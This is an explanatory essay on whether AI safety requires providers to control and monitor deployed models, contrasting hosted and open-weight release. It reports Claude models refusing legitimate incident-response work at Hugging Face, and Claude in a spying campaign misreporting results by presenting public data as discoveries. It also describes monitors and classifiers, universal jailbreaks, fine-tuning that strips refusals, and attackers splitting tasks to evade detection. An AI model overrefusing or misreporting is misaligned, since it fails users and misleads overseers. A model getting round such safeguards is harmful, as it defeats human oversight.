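# Whether AI safety requires central control and continuous monitoring of deployed models

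## Hosted models and released weights

Companies that build large AI models offer them to the public in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own computers and let people use it through an app or a programming interface, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Others publish the model as a set of files that anyone can download and run, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. A company can see what people do with a model it runs itself and can stop them, but it mostly cannot do either when people run the published files on their own.

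People who work on AI safety disagree about how much the difference between hosted models and released weights matters. Some think a capable model stays safe only under central control, where one party can decide who uses the model, block particular uses, change the model and withdraw it. They usually also want continuous monitoring, which means inspecting how people use the model on an ongoing basis so that someone can notice harm and stop it. Others put more trust in distributed safeguards, which are protections spread across many separate parties so that none depends on a single controller. Both positions rest on facts about what a model physically is and how it processes a request.

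### Weights

The published files contain the model's weights. All these systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's output becomes useful. After that, running the model means turning a user's text into numbers and doing a great deal of arithmetic with the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

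A hosted model, or closed model, has weights that stay with the provider, the organisation that runs it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training data and code, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach a restrictive licence. The missing parts matter little for questions of control, because the weights alone are enough to use and alter the model.

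### One request, on a hosted model

Suppose a user asks a model to find a flaw in a company's web server and write a program that exploits it. The company's security team and a thief might both send that request in exactly the same words.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a family of models in July, describes how a request reaches a hosted model. The request arrives under an account, and a provider can add a know-your-customer check, which means verifying the customer's identity before supplying the service. Businesses that pass on requests from their own users can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

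The next step is a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether the text is about cybersecurity, or about biology and chemistry. A request for a cake recipe needs no further check, but the web server request goes to a slower model that compares the exchange with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

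The main model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, though this training does not remove the underlying knowledge. If the model starts to answer anyway, additional classifiers on the two larger GPT-5.6 models monitor the network's internal activity as it generates text. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the output pauses for a second check, then either resumes or stops permanently. The two-tier system checks both the user's prompts and the model's answers.

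These safeguards are imperfect. On test cases that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, the two tiers together caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cybersecurity testing, often within hours. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. The institute knew more about the safeguards than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the vulnerabilities the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them.

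A provider can also redirect flagged requests instead of blocking them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. More than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch.

The provider of a hosted model can also log each exchange, whatever its outcome. Anthropic announced at the same launch that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, because some attacks are spread over many requests, none of which looks alarming on its own. Businesses with confidential data often want a provider to keep nothing. By September Anthropic was offering them new safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company considers these equivalent to zero retention, though they still let it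 police malicious use.

Later review uses those records. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions and then examines each account's summaries together. This can reveal, for instance, an automated influence operation, which may consist of hundreds of posts that are each harmless. Investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and follow hacker forums. Consequences for users range from a warning to losing the account. OpenAI also has intermediate steps, such as stricter blocking or inviting users to verify their identity and apply for wider access.

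Monitoring can look for misbehaviour by the model rather than the user. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring for this in all external use where the model operates tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release also added a way to make the model refuse more requests from users the provider has flagged as possible risks.

### The same request, on a downloaded copy

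A user can download an open-weight model from Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing such files, and enter the same prompt they would send to a hosted model. The developer has no account for this user, and no classifier scans the prompt unless the user has installed one. The model may still refuse, because refusal training changed the weights the user downloaded.

If an open-weight model refuses a request, the user can fine-tune it or look for a derivative model, a modified version already published by someone else. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and it can add abilities or remove safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The modified model then answers the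 request, and any log stays on the user's own disk, where nobody reviews it.

Small open-weight models run on a laptop, but the largest ones need substantial computing power and skill to run, and more to fine-tune. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that misuse of the largest models is mostly limited to well-resourced groups. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

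People without such hardware can use an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models for customers on its own machines. Because requests pass through its servers, the host could check accounts, run classifiers and keep logs. But it can do so only for its own customers, and a customer who dislikes its rules can switch to another host.

### Five powers and what becomes of them

The provider of a hosted model can choose who uses it, see how they use it, block requests, change the model and withdraw it. Releasing the weights weakens each of these powers, but to different degrees.

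A developer that releases a model's weights immediately loses the ability to choose who uses it. A licence can forbid certain people or purposes, but it binds only those whom the developer can identify and is willing to take to court. The developer also can no longer see how the model is used, so it cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful act back to its source, as Tse and colleagues point out. It is left with crude measures such as download counts. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues, but OpenAI can learn almost nothing about what happened afterwards. Researchers are working on ways to trace models after download. The provider of a hosted model also has only a partial view, since it sees requests and answers but seldom what the customer does with them.

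Blocking survives only as the refusals inside the weights, for as long as nobody trains them away.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't change the copies already in use and can only offer a new version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chat model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, the change applied to all users. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version just as quickly, but downstream users decide whether to adopt it, and any flaw in the old version remains in every product that still uses that version.

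Of the controls available for hosted models, withdrawal works least well once weights are released. A provider can switch off a hosted model for everyone, and Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. A developer can take down a download page, and sites such as Hugging Face can remove copies posted by others. Bengio and colleagues consider such removal a significant barrier to casual misusers, but it does not affect copies already on private disks. A company can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release.

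All five powers also depend on the weights staying secret. A thief who copied the weights from a provider's servers could run the model privately, as anyone can with an open-weight model, but without the preparation a developer might have done before a planned release. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of such a theft.

### Why the safeguards come off

A filter is a program separate from the model. On a hosted service, the provider runs it before and after the model on its own servers, where the user cannot remove it. If a developer publishes a filter with the weights, the user's computer has to run it, and the user can leave it out without changing how the model works. Publishing one still has some benefits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists protection against accidents and unsophisticated misusers,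 and a ready-made safeguard for businesses that build products on the model.

Refusal training is part of the weights, but it changes how the model responds to requests without removing the chemistry or programming knowledge it learned earlier. Fine-tuning continues the training process with whatever examples a person supplies, and a modest amount can undo the refusals while leaving that knowledge in place. Developers have tried to train models to resist this, but the UK AI Security Institute found that dozens of training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo the methods then available. Ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals by accident. A different kind of safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data, which leaves less for fine-tuning to bring back.

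### Degrees of release

Several arrangements fall between keeping a model inside the laboratory and letting anyone download it, and a company can use more than one of them for the same model.

Trusted access means releasing a sensitive capability only to vetted users, such as security teams. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together, are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with classifiers and gave a small group of security organisations and infrastructure companies access to Mythos, which has the cybersecurity blocks lifted. OpenAI has a similar programme that lets security professionals who verify their identity do work the system would otherwise block, such as analysing malicious software. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

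In a staged release, the developer gives access to larger and larger groups and watches what happens at each step before going further. A model might go to outside testers, then to paying customers through a hosted service, and only then onto a download page, which is the one step the developer can't reverse.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a version of the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Researchers have used such services to remove safeguards from closed models, and customers can disguise harmful training data as harmless. But the altered model still runs where the provider can filter its answers, read its logs and delete it.

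Other, more experimental schemes include splitting a model so that some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's. Splitting is slow because the two parts must keep exchanging data, and Casper and colleagues note that in work on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct the developer's part.

The most open form of release is full download, with or without the training data and code. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. Until then, a developer can still update filters, revoke access or shut the system down.

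### Measuring what a release adds

People arguing over a particular release often discuss its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on biology questions relevant to weapons before publishing it in August 2025. Other downloadable models scored about as well, so by that measure the release would give a misuser little additional help.

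Whether a release looks acceptable depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable, but Bengio and colleagues warn that the small increases can add up to a large one. The baseline also changes with the capability lag, the time between a hosted model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Early in 2026, they estimated this lag at less than a year.

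The offence-defence balance describes whether an ability helps attackers or defenders more once it is widespread. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both maintainers who want to fix them and intruders who want to get in. Which side gains more is an empirical question that is hard to settle. Zhang stresses that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to guard every point of entry. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that wide access favoured defenders for the time being, because GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. It added that this advantage might narrow. Two months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

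## The argument for central control and its rivals

On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and said it would soon publish all of them. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot said K3 performed close to the level of Anthropic's Fable. Krywko (2026) wrote in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that demand was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers after three days. Once the weights came out on 27 July, other companies could run the model themselves. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Alibaba and Huawei already had systems ready for it, built on their own chips.

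The release alarmed officials in Washington. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, both to prevent a crippling cyberattack and to protect the American lead (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). It had also considered sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of copying American models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another.

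On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft also published the letter, and by 3 August it counted more than 270 companies and organisations among the signatories. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining. Much of the letter concerns economics: cheaper access to AI, more competition, and less dependence on a single supplier. The signatories also claimed that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, but conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

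Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's reply. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that a ban would miss the people he worries about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He most fears an authoritarian government having the most powerful models, and publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger. His second fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open-weight models may well be riskier than closed ones in these respects, because developers can hardly guard, monitor or withdraw them.

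He asked for three measures instead of a ban: tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### Who stood to gain

Nearly everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Forlini points out that users of those models could become its main customers as OpenAI and Anthropic start building their own chips. Replit, a signatory that builds its services on other companies' models, welcomed the price pressure from Chinese competitors. Moonshot gains too, because publishing K3 lets the model spread far beyond the company's own computers.

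Companies that sell access to closed models benefit when governments restrict open ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his goal.

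OpenAI is harder to place. Before the letter appeared, it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. OpenAI then signed the letter defending those models. Forlini suspects that the company mainly feared a government that decides which models anyone may sell.

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, extends the list of interested parties to academics like himself, whose research depends on open models. A Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, he thinks these interests have kept the debate shallow on all sides, but he does not dismiss the safety concerns. Because the interests are spread so widely, they are little help in deciding who is right.

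### The argument in steps

Amodei's reply contains pieces of the case for central control without assembling them. A fuller version appears in a February 2026 post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, whose author values open models highly and opposes regulating them today. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Some AI models can enable severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems.
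2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can strip out the safeguards that its developer trained into it.
3. Training therefore can't prevent the harm, and someone has to prevent it while people are using the model.
4. Only the party that runs the model can see the requests and refuse to answer them.

It follows that a model with such abilities is safe only while a responsible party keeps the weights and runs the model itself.

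The claim that models can enable severe harm is the hardest to test. The February post cites an exam on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, on which OpenAI's older model o1 scored about 87% and human experts 60%. Building a weapon also requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill. The post also cites a later test in which models outperformed virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, which is closer to the practical skill an attacker would need.

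The evidence that people can strip out trained safeguards is better, since they have already done it to thousands of models. This part of the argument would not apply if a developer left the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Amodei grants that something like this may work, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules.

### What the steps take for granted

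Even if all four steps are true, they don't fully support the conclusion, which also requires the party in control to be able and willing to prevent harm. Even OpenAI's layered filters have gaps. A provider may also be unwilling, since every blocked customer costs it money and outsiders can seldom check how hard it is trying. However, a provider is a known company that can be held to account. Artzi notes that when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had a liable party to turn to.

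The argument also assumes that controlling one model keeps the ability scarce. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, the provider's refusal protects nobody. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. The cost of reaching any fixed level also falls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues expect so many organisations to become able to train risky models that control would require governments to supervise very small developers, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

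So central control of a single model mostly provides extra time, and how much depends on what other developers do. This helps explain why Amodei's proposals extend far beyond Anthropic's own servers. Limits on chips and distillation would slow developers whom American law can't reach. He also says that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part, and he thinks shared fear of biological weapons might make that possible. On 28 July he joined 1,324 employees of AI companies in asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

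Finally, the argument assumes that no protection outside the model is good enough. To cause harm with a model's answer, the user still has to send the email, break into the network or grow the virus, and other people may be able to stop that. Most of the rival positions start by questioning this assumption.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that safety requires central control can mean several things, and people in the dispute often argued against a version their opponents did not hold.

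Hardly anyone argues that all models need central control. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". The harshest criticism came from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Even he was objecting to their dominance, which is different from wanting every model kept closed.

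A narrower claim is that central control is necessary only for models above some threshold of danger. The February post comes close to this claim, though its author still hopes that somebody will find an alternative. Tse and colleagues also accept that whether a release is too dangerous depends on a threshold, even though one of the two organisations behind their framework publishes open-weight models. They argue that a provider can tolerate a somewhat more dangerous model because its filters and access rules reduce the risk, and that a developer who gives up those protections should set lower limits. They would judge each model by its abilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could withstand the misuse.

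Amodei does not go as far as the threshold claim. He wants a threshold for testing, and thinks the tests should show whether an open model is riskier and whether its developer can reduce the risk. If a model failed, its developer presumably could not publish the weights, at least in that form. But he allows that an open model could pass, whereas on the strict version of the argument a model with dangerous abilities never could.

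A much stronger claim is that central control would be sufficient as well as necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, came nearest to it in an exchange quoted in the February post. He expected that a small developer might publish a dangerous model in 2028, about a year behind the leaders. By then, he thought, an "army of superintelligences" controlled by others would probably discover any terrorists who used it, though he said he was not confident. His scenario also depends on those systems having the surveillance powers of the American intelligence agencies, so controlling the best models would not be enough by itself.

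The letter's signatories write that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe". This is a good argument against the view that central control is sufficient, but it doesn't refute the threshold claim, because central control can be necessary even if it sometimes fails. The signatories do disagree with Amodei about the burden of proof. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while he wants tests before release. A provider that hosts its model can wait for evidence of harm and then act on it, but if the weights have been released, the evidence may come too late for anyone to withdraw the model.

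### Single points of failure

The signatories argue that keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "single points of failure". In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. The term fits some AI dangers better than others.

It applies very well to dependence on suppliers. When the US government forced Fable and Mythos off the market in June 2026, a business that relied on them alone had no alternative. If two independent suppliers are each unavailable 2% of the time, both are unavailable only 0.04% of the time.

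Having more companies hold a model, however, makes it harder to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands. Suppose that each company holding such a model has a 2% chance each year of losing the weights to a thief. With one company, the chance of a year without a theft is 98%. With twenty, it is about 67%, because a single theft anywhere is enough. Publishing the weights gives everyone access to them. The letter's phrase therefore supports having many suppliers of ordinary AI services, but gives little reason to have many holders of a model that could help to start a pandemic.

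The signatories make two further security arguments. One is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. For example, when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its own systems, the Claude models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one, and the team turned to an open-weight model from Z.ai. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the case to argue that the guardrails of closed models can create security problems of their own. Trusted access could in principle help such a team without giving everyone else the same capabilities, if the team is vetted before the emergency.

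Amodei doubts that wide access favours defenders in general. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He says defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. Software companies can often release a fix within days, so evidence from cybersecurity may be a poor guide to biology. He and the signatories could both be right about the cases they have in mind.

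The other security argument for open weights is that they let more people look for faults. Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work internally requires the weights. But outsiders also test closed models, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6, although they need the company's cooperation. Weights without the training data also show only part of how a model came to behave as it does. Stanford HAI's *Open-weight models aren’t enough*, which calls for truly open-source models, reports that James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, supports the letter's aim but thinks it doesn't go far enough.

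### Concentration of power

Another objection to central control is that it concentrates power, which would be true even if every provider ran perfect safeguards. Whoever decides who can use a very capable model, and for what, has a great deal of power over everyone else. The provider might abuse that power, or a government might take it over. The Brookings commentary warns that if a handful of closed providers dominate, they may shape the rules in their own favour and keep new companies out. The February post expresses deep worry about misuse but still calls open models one of the few checks on the power of the leading AI companies.

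Amodei also fears concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian states. He proposes keeping the best chips away from them, which would leave the strongest models with American companies. This will only partly reassure someone who distrusts those companies or the government that regulates them.

Open weights reduce the problem less than their supporters suggest. Few organisations have the hardware to run K3, and far fewer could have trained it. Artzi asks who will keep paying to train such models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a large model takes expensive machines and electricity. He suspects that Chinese industrial policy pays for some of it, in which case users of open models depend on continued state subsidies for new ones. No provider or government can take back the models they already have, which protects users from being cut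 off but also makes a dangerous model impossible to withdraw.

### Safety outside the model

In their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the more basic assumption that safety is a property of the model. They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on information the model doesn't have.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the criminal never has to show the model. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse ordinary office correspondence. They argue that biology raises a similar difficulty, because most questions a bioterrorist would ask are general questions about biology. They allow a few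 exceptions, such as sexual images of children, where the material is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where an attacker has to use the model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links, for example, stop phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should test models mainly to give defenders early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and that outside groups should lead this testing because a company has little reason to look for dangers it can't fix.

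This is a strong argument against relying on refusal training, but a weaker one against central control. A provider knows things the model doesn't, such as who the customer is and what else the account has asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the ability to monitor queries and identify misuse afterwards a notable potential advantage of closed models, and consider it far easier than building safety into the model. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. In 2024 they found little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it.

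Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is out of date. They cited an assessment that open models added little cybersecurity risk in automated searches for software flaws, but models have since become much better at finding them. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context still holds, because a company and a thief may ask for the same flaw in the same words, but answering the thief is now more dangerous.

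*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to any blanket rule about where safeguards belong, because some work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes judgement.

Much of the disagreement is over who should supply the protection around a model. Supporters of central control want filters, logs and account checks because they believe the weights can't be relied on to keep a model safe. They think the provider has to supply these protections because only the provider sees the requests. Narayanan and Kapoor also want protection around the model, but they would leave much of the work to email services, social media platforms, laboratories and others who can stop an attack later, often without knowing whether AI was involved.

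### Adapting society

Bernardi and colleagues set out what those other parties could do. They use "adaptation" to mean measures that reduce the harm from an AI ability after it has spread, regardless of who has it or how they got it. They compare this with climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions and also build defences against the warming that will happen anyway.

They describe harm as a chain that starts when someone develops an ability and others gain access to it. Someone then uses it dangerously, the use succeeds in doing some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Central control works on the early part of the chain. Adaptation works on the rest, and the authors illustrate it with a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails to a company's staff:

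- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' contact details private, and the state can threaten punishment.
- **Defence** stops an attempt from succeeding. Staff learn to recognise suspicious messages, and only a few of them can open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a successful attack. The company might, for instance, have planted false documents among the real ones, so that the thief can't trust what he has stolen.

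These measures work equally well against criminals who use closed models, open models or no AI, because none of them requires knowing which model was used. They also don't restrict legitimate users, whereas a filter that blocks questions about viruses hinders students and doctors.

Adaptation is slow, which is a serious weakness. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after people widely understood them. AI abilities spread within months, and some kinds of damage may be irreversible. Adaptation also costs money, and much of it comes from people who had no part in building the model. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise object that developers keep the profits while everyone else pays for defences outside the model, and say they know of no legal tool that would change this.

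For these reasons, researchers who favour adaptation seldom propose replacing control with it. Bernardi and colleagues call it a complement, and recommend staged release partly because it gives others time to prepare. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) holds that preparing society must "reinforce, not replace" the governance of advanced models. The Singapore Consensus has made societal resilience a fourth main area of safety research, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control after deployment, because gaps have appeared in prevention.

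If open-weight models will match a closed model's abilities within a year, its provider can't keep those abilities scarce for long. The provider can still give software maintainers, hospitals and vaccine makers a head start, though its value depends on whether they use it. This is a more modest purpose for central control than the one in the stepwise argument.

### The case for watching everyone

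*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers the possibility that a dangerous technology spreads and no defence works against it. The paper covers technology in general and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

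Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in specific ways. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Today states have only a limited ability to prevent crimes and to solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

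To show how this could go wrong, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would fail because some people don't care about punishment. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. States could protect themselves only by catching every one of them before they attacked.

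Bostrom describes what that might take in his "High-tech Panopticon", where everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they come in, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It would also make encryption useless against the authorities, who could see whatever people type or view on their screens.

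That last feature is why the idea keeps coming up in arguments about open-weight models. Once someone runs a model on a private computer, full monitoring would mean watching the person or the machine. The February post reluctantly considers something like global surveillance because its author sees no other proposal for dealing with severe threats from open models. The author doubts that any country could set it up alone or in time, and fears what it would do to people's freedom.

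Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon outright. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says it gives a reason for more surveillance that other reasons might outweigh. Such a system could help a despot crush opposition, and he warns that even an unused one would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He also worries that a captured world government would be a single point of failure, a phrase the letter's signatories later used about closed models. He argues for starting early because nobody could build a reliable system in the days or hours after a black ball appears.

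The economist Robin Hanson responded to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He objected that Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for new dangers. He also said he had never seen data showing that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Those data predate today's AI models, so they can't settle whether AI will create such a trend, but they shift the burden of proof onto those who predict one. Hanson also thinks that rules designed around extreme and unlikely cases tend to be bad.

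Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. If repression radicalises people in this way, a Panopticon might increase the number of potential destroyers. His evidence is a novel, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. He would rather map possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones before anyone builds them.

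Amodei is a strong critic of mass surveillance. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which the February post quotes, he suggests that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. So he accepts monitoring by a provider on its own servers but rejects much of what it would take to extend that monitoring to everyone else's computers. He is left with testing models before release and slowing the spread of dangerous abilities.

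Bostrom also proposes more limited steps for the fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biotechnology, for example, a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. This resembles a hosted AI model, in that the customer gets the product while the provider keeps the machine and sees every order.

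## A spying campaign caught by provider monitoring

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It concluded that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and in November it described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic ran the model itself, so the case gives some idea of what a provider's monitoring can do against a skilled attacker.

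### What the attackers did

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands and operate other programs, and connected it mostly to open-source tools that security professionals use to test networks.

A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, searched for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People stepped in mainly to approve important moves, such as starting a break-in or deciding which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked on a victim's database for 2 to 6 hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

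Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, based on the number and speed of the requests. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins in which Claude had already extracted passwords, system settings and sensitive operational data. There was also evidence that the attackers had handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

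Claude's refusal training did not stop the campaign, partly because each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Investigators then spent ten days working out how far the operation extended. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers worked unnoticed.

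### What outsiders could check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had made its account hard to verify and had described things attackers could already do with existing tools, CyberScoop reported. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, other experts doubt that the attacks were as autonomous as Anthropic said, and one of them, Daniel Card, calls the whole thing a "marketing stunt".

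A consultant quoted by The Stack described Anthropic's report as "90% Flex 10% Value". The most practical complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as the tools used or the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Toby Murray pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without them, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too.

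The argument over Claude's autonomy matters fairly little here, because Anthropic would have found and banned the same accounts if Claude had done only half the work. The missing indicators matter more, because only Anthropic held the evidence and a victim it failed to identify had no way of finding out. The public also has only Anthropic's word that its monitoring worked, and the company benefits from looking vigilant.

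Anthropic has since become more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators of compromise for several operations. In one of these, a Russian espionage group used a method that Microsoft had already described in July. This makes the newer accounts easier to check, but it doesn't confirm the 2025 one.

### From a request to a ban

Anthropic's monitoring now has several stages, some of which it added after the campaign.

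The first check happens while Claude is answering. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Claude produces each piece of text, a probe, which is a simple formula, computes a score from the numbers inside the network. The model already calculates those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation and can check everything. When the score is high, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. SC Media describes a similar two-stage system for cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5.

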